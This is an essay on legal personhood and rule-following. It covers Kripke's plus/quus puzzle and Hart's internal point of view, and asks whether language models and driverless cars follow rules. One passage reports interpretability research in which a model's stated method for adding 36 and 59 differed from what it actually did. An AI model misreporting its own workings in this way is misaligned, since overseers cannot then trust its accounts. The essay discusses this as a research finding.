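# Legal Personhood and the Capacities Needed to Follow Rules

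## Legal persons, duties and rules

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having rights, duties or both in its own name. In modern Western legal systems, every human being is a legal person from birth to death, and so are companies, universities and states. Lawyers call human beings natural persons and organisations artificial or juristic persons.

Naffine (2003), in *Who are Law's Persons?*, describes the making of legal persons as perhaps the greatest political act of law, since those who lack the status cannot act in law and generally count as property. Until the Civil War, American law treated enslaved people in many respects as property, though courts still held them responsible for their crimes. Well into the twentieth century, judges ruled that women were not "persons" for the purpose of standing for certain public offices. Today people argue about legal personhood for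 animals, rivers and AI systems.

A recurring idea in these disputes is that law consists largely of rules, and there seems little point in addressing a rule to someone who cannot understand it and act on it. This easily leads to the view that a legal person must be able to follow rules. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what legal persons have to be able to do, which varies greatly among them.

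### Three legal persons

A newborn, a company and an adult of sound mind are all legal persons, but they differ in what they can do. The newborn can inherit a house, and a court can award her damages if a careless driver injures her. She cannot sell the house, instruct a lawyer or commit a crime, and a parent or guardian acts for her. The adult acts for herself and is responsible for what she does. A company owns property, makes contracts and sues much as the adult does, but it has no body to injure and needs human beings to act for it. People can also buy and sell a company, so, as Naffine points out, it is both a person and property.

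| Legal position | Newborn | Company | Competent adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life and body | Yes | No body to protect | Yes |
| Owning property | Yes, in some countries through a trust | Yes | Yes |
| Being someone's property | No | Yes | No |
| Being a party to a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding to make the contract | Only through a guardian | Through directors and other agents | Yes |
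| Going to court | Only through a guardian | Through directors and other agents | Yes |
| Liability for crimes and other wrongs | No | Yes, though countries differ over crimes | Yes |

The newborn lacks legal capacity, the power to change one's own legal position by one's own acts, for example by making a contract. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* distinguishes capacity, which determines who may act on a person's behalf, from personhood, which babies have even though they lack capacity. The term "legal capacity" is ambiguous because some civil codes in continental Europe use it for the ability to hold rights, which infants have, and some human rights texts use it for both that ability and the power to change one's legal position.

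Capacity also comes in degrees. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), illustrates this with the Finnish statute on freedom of religion. The custodians of a child under twelve decide which religious community she belongs to. Once she is twelve, they need her written consent to change it, so she can block a change but cannot make one herself. At fifteen she may join or leave a community herself with their written consent. An adult needs nobody's permission. She is a legal person throughout, but she can do more with that status as she gets older.

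Lawyers disagree about whether a newborn can owe duties. If she owns a house, tax may fall due on it, and many civil-law lawyers would say that the duty to pay is hers. Kurki objects that nobody expects the infant to do anything. The guardian has to pay, and if the guardian changes, the new one has to. On his account, the duty belongs to a set of rights and duties in the child's name, which he calls her legal platform, but the guardian bears it. The money still comes out of the child's estate, which gives the civil-law view some support. That view implies that an entity can owe a duty it has no ability to perform, whereas Kurki's implies that every duty needs somebody who can act, even if the duty is in someone else's name.

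### Two pictures of the person

This quarrel rests on two pictures of what a legal person is. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held the purest version of the formal one. He treated "human being" as a concept of biology and "person" as a concept of legal analysis. On his view, a legal person is only the rights and duties that lawyers ascribe to a human being or to anything else. The first of Naffine's three types of legal person is close to this. Grear, in *Law's Entities*, quotes her description of it as "nothing more than the formal capacity to bear a legal right". Grear also borrows a comparison with arithmetic, that a number system needs the unit one, and one is neither an apple nor an orange. Gindis, in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, traces "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and argues that in law the word does not mean a rational being or a responsible subject. COHUBICOL,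 a research project on law and computing, uses a more recent image for the same idea, an avatar through which someone plays a role in law.

On the formal picture, an entity needs no abilities to be a legal person. Some defenders of this picture conclude that almost anything can be a legal person once a legislature or court decides it is. Kurki calls this position the Anything-Goes View.

The rival agency picture starts from the adult who makes a contract and keeps it. Naffine calls this adult the responsible subject, a human being who is rational and therefore answerable. Her remaining type of legal person, the living human being, has rights by virtue of being human. Grear stresses that fewer beings count as persons as one moves from the bare holder of rights to the living human being and then to the responsible subject. Much of the agency picture's appeal comes from criminal law, which the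 legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks presupposes rational agents. It is hard to see what a trial would be for if the accused could not have been a rational agent.

Newborns are a problem for the agency picture as an account of all legal persons. Its defenders must either deny that newborns are persons, which no modern Western legal system does, or explain them as a special case. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, record the argument that purposeful action cannot be essential to personhood, because personhood may serve to protect sentient or vulnerable beings. They also record the reply that personhood may not be the only legal instrument for protecting them, or the best one.

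The formal picture also has difficulty with things that have no interests and cannot act. Kurki asks whether a legislature could make a legal person of a sip of coffee he took in June 2022. It could pass the statute, but it is hard to say what the statute would mean, since nothing is good or bad for a sip of coffee and it cannot do anything. He concludes, largely following the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, that a legal person must at least have interests, and that the kind of personhood adults have also requires a capacity for rational and intentional action. Someone who believes that law is whatever the legislature enacts may object that the statute would still be valid. Kurki agrees, but replies that scholars still have to work out what a valid statute achieves. His reply seems right. The formal picture is still correct that officials decide who gets the status, but their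 decision does not give the recipient any ability to use it.

### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki's own proposal, the bundle theory, treats personhood as many lawyers treat ownership, as a collection of separate legal positions, which he calls incidents. No single incident is essential, and an entity may hold enough of them to be a person for some purposes only. Holding a right is not always enough, since animal welfare laws arguably give animals rights, yet lawyers do not class animals as persons. Being able to acquire rights by contract or purchase is not enough either. Kurki imagines a woman who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill with impunity, and he finds it strange to call her a legal person. The theory also allows for someone who is neither a person nor a thing, such as the medieval outlaw, who lost his rights but belonged to nobody.

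The incidents of legal personhood fall into two groups. Passive personhood consists of positions that an entity can hold without acting: protection of life, liberty and body, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, and recognition as the victim of a crime. Active personhood consists of positions that require the holder to act or answer for acts. It includes the competence to make contracts and manage one's affairs without a representative, as well as liability in criminal law and the law of damages. In Kurki's view, active personhood requires some agency, because nobody can use contracts without some understanding of what a contract is.

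Kurki admits that the theory draws no sharp line between persons and everything else, and that it is harder to explain than the view that a person is whoever holds rights. Raffael Fasel, one of his critics, would define a legal person more simply, as a holder of fundamental rights. The distinction between passive and active positions holds under either definition, and it lets us consider separately which abilities each legal position requires.

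### Why rules might need agents

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that lawmaking has an internal morality. Lawmakers must publish their laws, for example, must not apply them to past conduct, and must not demand the impossible. In a well-known argument in *The Morality of Law* (revised edition 1969), he set out the view of human beings behind these demands. Anyone who undertakes to govern people by rules is committed to seeing each of them as "a responsible agent" who can understand rules, follow them and answer for breaches, or as someone who can become one. The Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”* reproduces the passage.

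Fuller argued that judging a man by a secret or retroactive law shows indifference to his power to direct his own conduct. If he had no such power, the secret law would not insult him, but officials would be acting upon him rather than judging him. Fuller also noted that judges in every branch of law return to two standards, fault and intent. When a river shifts its bed and moves twenty acres from one owner to another, nobody intended it and nobody is to blame, so it is hard to say what justice requires. Fuller thought all legal problems would look like that one if lawyers gave up the idea of the responsible agent.

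The passage matters to Fuller's theory. Bennett's *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller* describes Kristen Rundle's study of Fuller, which makes human agency the key to his thought. But the passage concerns only what lawmakers must assume about the people they govern, and its words about becoming a responsible agent leave room for the newborn. It does not follow that every legal person must have these abilities at every moment, or that a company must have them apart from the people who run it. The argument from the river is the weaker of the two, since legislatures can and do settle such cases by rules that depend on neither fault nor intent.

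### Conforming, following, accepting

Fuller's word "follow" also has more than one meaning. Suppose a sign in a train's quiet coach forbids phone calls. One passenger makes no calls because his battery is dead. He conforms to the rule, meaning that he behaves as it requires, for whatever reason or for none. A second passenger feels her phone buzz, glances at the sign and doesn't answer. She follows the rule, meaning that she behaves as it requires because the rule requires it. A third passenger accepts the rule. He treats it as a standard for judging his own conduct and that of others, an attitude that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. He is annoyed with himself when he forgets and answers a call, and he thinks that a traveller shouting into a headset is in the wrong.

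A person can therefore accept a rule and still break it, while conforming to a rule requires no understanding, as with a baby asleep on her father's lap. A passenger who stays silent only to avoid a fine from the guard also merely conforms on these definitions. Her case is harder because she has to read the sign and restrain herself, just as the woman with the buzzing phone does.

Deliberate compliance of either sort draws on abilities that can come apart. Five are candidates for what law might require:

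- grasping the rule, which a tourist who cannot read the sign fails to do;
- noticing that it applies, that this is the quiet coach and that a voice message counts as a call;
- weighing it against other reasons, such as a call from a hospital (though Joseph Raz thought that a binding rule excludes some reasons from the scales altogether);
- controlling one's conduct, so that one leaves the phone alone after deciding to;
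- explaining or correcting oneself, by giving a reason for the call or by hanging up when someone points to the sign.

Answering for a breach, in Fuller's sense, seems to involve being able to explain it. It may involve less, since a fine costs the same whether or not the payer can explain the breach.

### Testing a capacity, or only the conduct

A court or an official can examine such abilities or ignore them. A capacity test checks whether someone can do something, such as understand a document. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the examiner has to infer it from conduct, such as answers to questions, and that evidence can mislead. A behavioural standard is a test that observable conduct alone can meet, whatever goes on inside the one being tested, so the man with the dead battery passes if the guard only listens for voices.

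Under contract law, a signature ordinarily binds the signer whether or not she has read the terms. But if she had advanced dementia when she signed, a court may ask whether she could understand what she was doing. The law also considers when a person had the relevant ability. Under Finnish criminal law, as Kurki describes it, a court may convict a defendant whose mind is unsound at the trial, as long as it was sound at the time of the crime. Age limits are simpler to apply than individual assessments. Nobody examines a Finnish fifteen-year-old's judgement before she changes her religion, because the legislature uses her age as a proxy for it.

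Both methods can lead to mistakes. A behavioural standard is easy to apply in public, but people can meet it by luck, so it predicts future behaviour poorly. A man who obeys a ban on phone use only because his battery is dead may break it once he charges his phone. A capacity test is better suited to predicting behaviour, but it can exclude someone who has never broken a rule.

The case of the newborn suggests that passive personhood requires none of the five abilities. It is an open question which of them active personhood requires. Making a contract may take different abilities from committing a crime, and a guardian or director may supply abilities that the legal person lacks. Some legal positions may require only the right conduct.

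## Adding 68 and 57: what makes an action the following of a rule

In the quiet coach, the passenger who lets her phone buzz follows the rule on the sign, while the man with the dead battery only conforms to it. This distinction assumes that there is a fact about which rule she is following. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein showed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) how hard it is to say what that fact consists in.

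One of Wittgenstein's examples is a pupil who has learned to write out the series 2, 4, 6, 8. He does it correctly up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way as before. None of his exercises went past 1000, so the teacher cannot point to one that contradicts him. Wittgenstein drew a paradox from such cases. With enough ingenuity, one can interpret a rule so that any action accords with it, and then it makes no sense to speak of obeying or breaking it.

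The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sustained argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. The argument bears on any claim that a person, an animal or a machine follows a rule.

### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she has made a mistake. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, which in words and symbols is:

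- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, in all other cases.

If she meant quus, and wants to go on using the word as she always has, she should have answered 5. Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, something must make it false, and the sceptic asks her what that is. His argument goes like this:

1. In every sum she has done so far, both numbers were below 57.
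2. For such numbers plus and quus give the same answers, so her past answers fit both.
3. If she meant plus, she ought now to answer 125. If she meant quus, she ought to answer 5.
4. Some further fact about her must therefore settle which she meant. The sceptic lets her cite anything, including everything that has ever gone through her mind, and assumes that she remembers it perfectly.
5. Every fact she cites either fits quus as well as plus, or is a mystery.
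6. So there was no fact about what she meant. Tomorrow the sceptic can say the same about today, so there is no such fact now either.

The argument is about whether there is anything for the person adding to be certain of, not about arithmetic or memory. Most commentators do not take it to be about how she can be certain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). The argument also applies to other words. A passenger who has kept quiet on every journey so far may have been following a rule against phone calls, or one against phone calls before next Tuesday.

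The argument depends on its fifth step. Kripke considers about ten kinds of fact. To succeed, one would have to pick out plus rather than quus, and explain why 125 is the answer she should give and not just the one she happens to give. Kripke rejects the reply that plus is the simpler hypothesis. He objects that simplicity helps us choose between two accounts of a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact to give an account of. Besides, she doesn't work out what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her own past behaviour.

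### What she would answer

A more promising reply is that what she means depends on the sums she would do, not just the sums she has done. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, perhaps to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum when asked. Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), calls Kripke's rejection of this view much more important and controversial than his rejection of facts about actual use.

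Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore define a new function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could manage in her lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. All her dispositions fit this function too. A defender might say that she would still give the sum if she had a large enough brain and lived long enough. Kripke answers that we have no idea what she would do then, and that she might go mad. A defender who says instead that she would give the sum if she could carry out her intentions is assuming the intention he was supposed to explain.

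Simon Blackburn pointed out that the fragility of a glass raises the same problem. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replied that the glass would at least still be the same sort of thing if it arrived. But a person who could add inaccessibly large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she is now capable of becoming world champion.

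Mistakes cause more trouble for the dispositional view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means plus and gets the sum wrong. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means a different function, addition without carrying, and her answers are always right. Similarly, a man in the quiet coach who always takes calls from his mother would be following a rule against all calls except hers. This is a serious defect in any theory that law might use, because anyone who broke a rule consistently enough would count as not having broken it.

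Jared Warren (2020) tries to repair the theory by counting only the answers she gives when she is clear-headed and sober and nothing is interfering with her thinking. This excludes mistakes caused by tiredness or drink. But even if she gives the sum under these conditions, she could mean plus and be answering correctly, or she could mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly. To exclude the second possibility, the definition of good conditions would have to mention what she means.

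Kripke thought nearly all these objections came down to one, which is that a rule determines what she *should* answer, but a disposition determines only what she *will* answer. Some philosophers deny that a word's meaning alone implies any "should", but their doubt has less force for legal rules, whose purpose is to set out what people ought to do. If the dispositional view were right, the only capacity needed to follow a rule would be a reliable tendency to behave as it requires, and following a rule would differ little from regularly conforming to it.

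### Counting marbles

Another natural reply is that the woman learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made from two heaps and one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he will reinterpret the words of that rule too.

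Lawyers know a milder form of this regress. Legislators who worry that the word "call" is unclear can add a section defining it, but the definition will contain words like "transmit" and "voice" that somebody has to apply. A definition may remove a real doubt, but it can't remove every possible doubt about how to apply it.

So people cannot apply every rule by first consulting another one. At some point they just act, or as Kripke put it, "I apply the rule blindly". This affects which abilities the law might require. A person may be able to explain why a voice message counts as a call, but her ability to follow the rule cannot consist entirely in having explanations, because she would then need another explanation for how to use each one.

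### The grocer and the castaway

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, concedes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. He argued that we do not need such a fact, and should ask instead when people are entitled to say "she means plus" and how saying it is useful to them. They are entitled to say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if her wrong answers are ordinary slips rather than wild ones like 5. Saying it is useful because people rely on one another, as a customer who wants five apples relies on the grocer to keep counting as he does.

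On this account, a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule. Kripke's example is a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since birth. When Crusoe calls something green, nothing distinguishes its being green from its seeming green to him, and Wittgenstein remarked that if whatever seems right is right, we cannot talk about "right". Kripke thought we can still say that Crusoe follows rules if we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him, but on this account no fact about Crusoe alone could make him a rule-follower.

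Blackburn objected that a community faces the same problem as Crusoe. A community's dispositions are finite too, so all its answers fit both addition and a quus-like function. And if the trouble with Crusoe is that whatever seems right to him is right, a community has the same trouble with whatever seems right to everyone. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that a practice needs regular repetition over time, which one person can manage. Another objection is that if no facts settle what a rule requires, it is unclear how there can be facts about when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, since entitlement is a matter of rules.

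These objections count against the claim that the community ultimately determines what is correct. They do less to weaken Kripke's description of how people decide whether to credit somebody with following a rule, which is roughly how teachers and examiners decide. On his account, a person must be able to respond enough like others in the community, and be open to their correction when they respond differently.

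### McDowell's signpost

John McDowell thinks that Kripke misread Wittgenstein and should never have accepted the problem. The sceptic can always find a deviant interpretation of a rule, but this matters only if understanding a rule means interpreting it. Straight after stating the paradox, Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation, and which shows itself in what people call obeying the rule and going against it. He compared a rule to a signpost. A walker who has grown up with signposts sees one and turns left, without first choosing among theories of what it might indicate.

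McDowell therefore holds that training in a custom lets a person see directly what a rule requires. He does not think one can explain this understanding in terms that do not already involve meaning. Kripke had called it desperate to treat meaning addition by "plus" as a basic state, not reducible to anything else, because it seems mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many sums. Boghossian raised a related worry. To act on a rule, one must apparently infer what it requires in the case at hand, but inferring itself involves following rules, so the regress seems to return. Alexander Miller, who builds on McDowell, answers that a trained person needs no inference between accepting the rule and applying it.

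Miller's answer seems right about ordinary cases, since nobody infers that 2 + 2 is 4. But it doesn't explain how a creature with no rules comes to have some, or how an observer could tell that the training has worked. McDowell would decline to explain the first without already relying on the idea of a rule. The second is the practical question for law, and his account gives a court little help with it beyond watching what the person does.

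### Pettit's pigeon

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* (2023), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit asks how creatures could come to follow rules. He imagines "humanoids", who are like us except that they do not yet follow rules, and considers which ordinary human habits would lead them to start. He is mainly interested in basic rules, which we follow without a definition to go by, such as the rule for calling something a game.

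Pettit starts with a pigeon that trainers have conditioned to peck at triangular doors for food. It responds to new doors of different colours, so it has picked up a pattern, and Pettit credits it with the belief that this door is triangular. He would credit a simple robot that did the same job with that belief too. But neither follows a rule about triangles. The pigeon attends to doors, not to triangularity, so it cannot try to get triangularity right.

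The humanoids come closer to following a rule because they do things together. If several of them hunt an animal they call a "tigroo", each must think about a kind of animal and assume that the others have the same kind in mind. But when two of them disagree about whether the creature in the bushes is a tigroo, they might walk away without settling it. Each would then be using "tigroo" for whatever strikes him as a tigroo, and he could not be wrong about that.

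Teaching changes this, because a humanoid who teaches another to recognise tigroos assumes that both are trying to pick out the same kind of animal. If they disagree, one of them must have missed something, perhaps because he was too far away or has poor eyesight. They check what most others think, and over time they learn which conditions cause mistakes. Each can then treat his own first reaction as something that may need correcting. In Pettit's view they are now following a rule, since they are deliberately trying to track something and know that they may fail. Majority agreement does not make an answer right, and a whole generation may share the same blind spot.

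Pettit also does not require constant concentration. He compares the experienced rule-follower to a cowboy who rides behind the herd singing and steps in only when an animal strays. We call things tomatoes out of habit, but if we bite into one and it tastes of pepper, we look again. Similarly, a regular traveller in the quiet coach may not think about the sign for years and still be following it, provided she would turn her phone off if she heard it ring.

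Self-correction is the capacity that matters most here, and membership of a practice explains how creatures acquire it. Pettit concedes in a footnote that a solitary humanoid could conceivably notice that his own judgements vary and learn to discount the bad ones, though Pettit thinks this unlikely. If this is possible, other people are the usual route to rule-following but not a necessary part of it. Miller has suggested that Pettit's story may be circular, because the humanoids might already need rules in order to teach. Pettit answers that they need only behave as if certain assumptions were true, without thinking them through. It is fair to ask whether such behaviour already counts as following a rule, but his account at least gives an observer something to look for, since someone who follows a rule will tend to notice and repair her own mistakes.

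### The calculator and its designer

Kripke also considered whether a machine could answer the sceptic. The woman might build one that adds and point to it as proof of what she means. But a calculator, like her, is finite, and its wires can melt and its gears can slip. When it prints a wrong answer, we call that a malfunction. Kripke argued that what counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer intended the machine to carry out. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, argues that this is a difficulty for defenders of machine rule-following, because to call the answer 5 a malfunction, one must already know that the machine was running addition and not quaddition.

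Suppose two calculators have identical parts and both print 125 for 68 + 57. One engineer meant hers to add, and it works as she intended. The other meant his to compute quus but forgot a component. You couldn't tell which calculator is faulty by examining the calculators alone.

This hardly matters for ordinary machines, because we can usually learn what a machine is for from its designer or manual. It is harder with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Their developers want correct arithmetic, but nobody writes the procedure a model uses to add. Instead, a training process adjusts a very large number of internal values until the output improves. The developers therefore intend a result without intending a method for reaching it, and one has to look inside the model to find the method it uses.

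### How a language model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", internal components that people can more easily interpret. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then tested the result by suppressing some of them in the model itself.

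Researchers found that a language model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When a user asked the model how it had done this, its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method for doing the sums.

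The model could still have been adding, even though its explanation was false. Carrying is one way to add, but plenty of people would add 36 and 60 and then subtract 1. The false explanation shows that a model's account of its conduct can be a poor guide to what produced that conduct. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer. Asking a system for its reasons can therefore be an unreliable way to test whether it follows a rule.

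Evidence of this kind can distinguish a model that has stored whole sums from one that combines parts of them. The same last-digit features were also active outside explicit sums, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, which suggests a reusable component. Tracing might also reveal a separate branch that outputs 5 whenever a number reaches 57, which would be excellent evidence of quus.

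Failing to find such a branch would also be some evidence that the model is adding, if David Lewis was right. Lewis accepted the naive answer to Kripke, which is that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, quadding is doing something different, and nothing in the woman constitutes an intention to do something different. His critics reply that it is unclear what makes one mathematical function more natural than another, and that naturalness does not explain why she *should* answer 125. The second criticism also applies to tracing features. A complete map of the model would show what it does with every number it can handle, but we would still have to supply the standard of correctness ourselves.

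*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) discusses a later study of models' knowledge of themselves. Jack Lindsey planted the internal representation of a known concept in a model and found that the model's reports about its own state sometimes changed accordingly. He concluded that current models have a limited form of introspection, which is highly unreliable and varies with context. So a model's account of itself need not always repeat what people usually write, but one could not safely rely on it.

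### Longer sums

Another test gives a model longer numbers to add, without examining its internals. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, compare a model's training data with the woman's past sums, since both are finite and fit many rules. More digits make a sum longer without changing the rule, so a model that has learned to add should get longer sums right, or at least get worse gradually. The models they tested were almost perfect on sums of the lengths found in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies proposed by other researchers extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but the sudden drop remained.

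This is good evidence that those models had not learned a general procedure. Kripke's sceptic, however, predicts nothing about performance, although Barman and colleagues present the result as what the quus problem predicts. His argument applies just as well to a woman who adds perfectly all her life, and if the models had succeeded at thousand-digit sums, he would have moved his threshold further out. Nor does failure on long sums prove that a system was never adding, or Smith's forgotten carrying would prove the same about her. The collapse does undermine the explanation that the models had learned the rule and merely made slips, as a tired person might. People make more slips as sums get longer, but one extra digit does not usually make them hopeless at addition.

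The paper proposes testing whether a model can state a general rule and then use it. One experiment uses 214 pairs of school word problems. For each pair, the model has to write down the function behind the first problem, with variables in place of the numbers, and then apply it to the second, which has a different story and different quantities. This separates grasping a rule from applying it, much as one would want to with a human pupil. The paper also cites several interpretability studies from 2026 as evidence that models may learn something close to a concept with variables in it. None of this answers the sceptic, who can reinterpret the written function as easily as he reinterpreted "count", but such evidence would make it much more reasonable to rely on the model in untried cases.

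### Does a machine have to belong to a practice?

Some philosophers think that no test of this sort could be enough. In *Robots and Rule-following* (2004), Diane Proudfoot reads Alan Turing as judging machine intelligence by behaviour alone, and Wittgenstein as also considering a machine's history and surroundings. She argues that on Wittgenstein's view most future robots and computers, perhaps all, will not use language, have concepts or reason, however well they perform. She takes this as an objection to the hope of building a thinking thing, but not to building high-performance information systems.

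Fenoglio applies a similar thought to language models. When a person asserts something, others can challenge her, ask for her reasons and hold it against her if she is wrong. People also treat a model's sentences as right or wrong, but they do all the judging and bear all the responsibility. He thinks this is due to the model's position, so no improvement in capability would change it and no behaviour could count as evidence against it. Barman and colleagues make the narrower point that people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is measured only against a benchmark, a fixed record of other people's judgements.

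Language models do have a history of correction, since training compares their output with a target or a rating and adjusts them to do better. On Pettit's account this is closer to the conditioning of the pigeon than to the teaching of the humanoids, because it doesn't require the model to regard its answer as a possible mistake. But models also revise answers when a user points out an error, and some of them run a program, detect that it fails and rewrite it. This looks more like self-correction. Whether it amounts to trying to get something right is open to dispute, but the dispute is at least partly about facts that researchers can investigate, such as whether a model finds its own errors without a hint and whether it keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly objects.

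Those who think that internal structure or robust generalisation is enough can also appeal to the castaway. If a solitary Crusoe could learn to correct himself, as Blackburn believes and Pettit partly allows, then following rules does not strictly require taking part in a community, and it would be arbitrary to require this only of machines. Proudfoot's emphasis on history faces a further difficulty. Two systems could be alike in every part and equally reliable in every future case, yet on her view their different histories could mean that only one of them follows rules. She may accept that, but someone deciding whether to trust one of the systems with a task would find it hard to care about the difference.

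Fenoglio's claim is easier to defend but less informative. People can grant a position, and he leaves open whether future institutions might grant it to artificial systems. His criterion then resembles the formal picture of the legal person, on which officials decide who has the status regardless of what the recipient can do. We can use it to determine who answers for a breach, but not whether a given system will notice that a rule applies to a new case or change course when someone corrects it.

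## Stopping at a red light: human drivers and driverless cars

A traffic officer usually needs to know only whether a driver stopped at the red light, not what she means by the rule. H. L. A. Hart used this example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to explain what it is to accept a rule. It also shows how far people, and perhaps machines, can comply with the law without accepting its rules.

Hart imagined someone who watches a busy junction without taking part in the traffic and notices that cars nearly always stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the light as a sign that they will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. If he watches for long enough, he can also predict that other drivers will honk at anyone who goes through. The drivers, however, treat the light as a signal *for them* to stop. They take it as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising those who don't. Hart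 thought that an observer who recorded only the regularities would miss a whole side of the drivers' social life.

### What it takes to accept a rule

The drivers take the internal point of view, like the passenger in the quiet coach who is annoyed with himself for answering a call. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro warns against confusing this with the point of view of anyone inside the practice. His counterexample is the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who takes an interest in the law only to avoid punishment. The bad man drives on the same roads as everyone else, so he is an insider, but he doesn't accept the rules.

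On Shapiro's reading, someone who accepts a rule commits to behaving in several ways. A driver who accepts the rule about red lights intends to stop at them, criticises drivers who go through, doesn't object when others make the same criticism, and uses words like "ought" and "wrong" to express it. She doesn't have to think the rule is morally right. Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do, and a judge may apply the law just to earn a salary.

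A judge who works for the money can accept the law, while a driver who stops only to avoid a fine does not, because they use the rule differently. The judge decides cases by it and regards a colleague who ignores it as mistaken. The driver would consider himself free to cross if he knew that nobody would catch him, and he would have no complaint against another driver who did so. Hart also denied that accepting a rule involves any special feeling of compulsion, which makes it harder to rule out acceptance by a machine merely because it has no feelings. However, he did require a "critical reflective attitude", and it is unclear what would count as one in a machine.

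### Officials and everyone else

Hart thought that a legal system needs officials who accept its basic rules, above all the rule of recognition, which determines what counts as law. British judges, for example, apply what Parliament enacts and would criticise a judge who refused to. Ordinary citizens, he thought, need not accept the law as long as they obey most of it, whatever their motive.

Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, explains that a particular rule, such as a ban on jaywalking, can be valid even if everybody breaks it, so long as people generally obey the rest of the law. Hart also thought that many citizens, perhaps most, have no general idea of what makes something a law in their country. He admitted that a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", but saw no reason to deny that it had a legal system.

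The officials need more than habit, because a habit gives nobody a right to make laws. Shapiro points out that people do not normally reproach themselves for breaking a habit, such as saying "um". If judges had only a habit of applying statutes, a judge who stopped would be unusual, but the others would have no grounds for calling her wrong.

Knowlton, in *HLA Hart’s Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, imagines computerised legislators that watch how people behave and add a rule when departures from a pattern meet with enough hostility. Like Hart's observer at the junction, they could record that people stop at red lights, and that others get angry when someone doesn't, without understanding why. One could add that a crowd's anger at a stranger may express only prejudice, and a legislator that just counted hostile reactions might turn that prejudice into law.

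Knowlton also argues that a machine cannot criticise itself, because somebody outside it must tell it that its answer was wrong. Some language models now detect and repair faults in their own programs, so this is no longer true in general. But even if Knowlton is right about officials, her argument does not count against driverless cars. A car is like an ordinary road user, who under Hart's theory need only obey the rules, and for most purposes conformity is enough. Still, a car that conforms for the wrong reason may stop conforming when circumstances change, as the passenger with the dead battery may once he charges his phone.

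### What a rule excludes

Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what is missing from the bad man's reasoning. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he distinguished reasons for doing something from reasons to act, or not to act, on other reasons. One of his examples is a soldier whose commander orders him to take a civilian's van. The soldier may think this is a bad idea, but he thinks it isn't for him to act on his own view of the merits. The order gives him a reason to take the van and a reason not to act on some of the reasons against taking it. Raz called this second kind of reason an exclusionary reason.

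On this account, a driver who treats the red light as binding can be well aware that she is late for work without acting on it. She may do better this way than by deciding at each junction whether crossing would be safe, because a driver in a hurry is a poor judge of that and other drivers need to know what she will do. But the rule excludes only some reasons, so she can treat it as binding and still cross to escape a lorry whose brakes have failed.

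Stephen Perry, a critic of Raz, suggested that excluding a reason may be only the extreme case of giving it less weight than usual. A driver who gave her lateness a hundredth of its normal weight would stop at red lights just as a driver who excluded it would, unless being on time mattered enormously to her.

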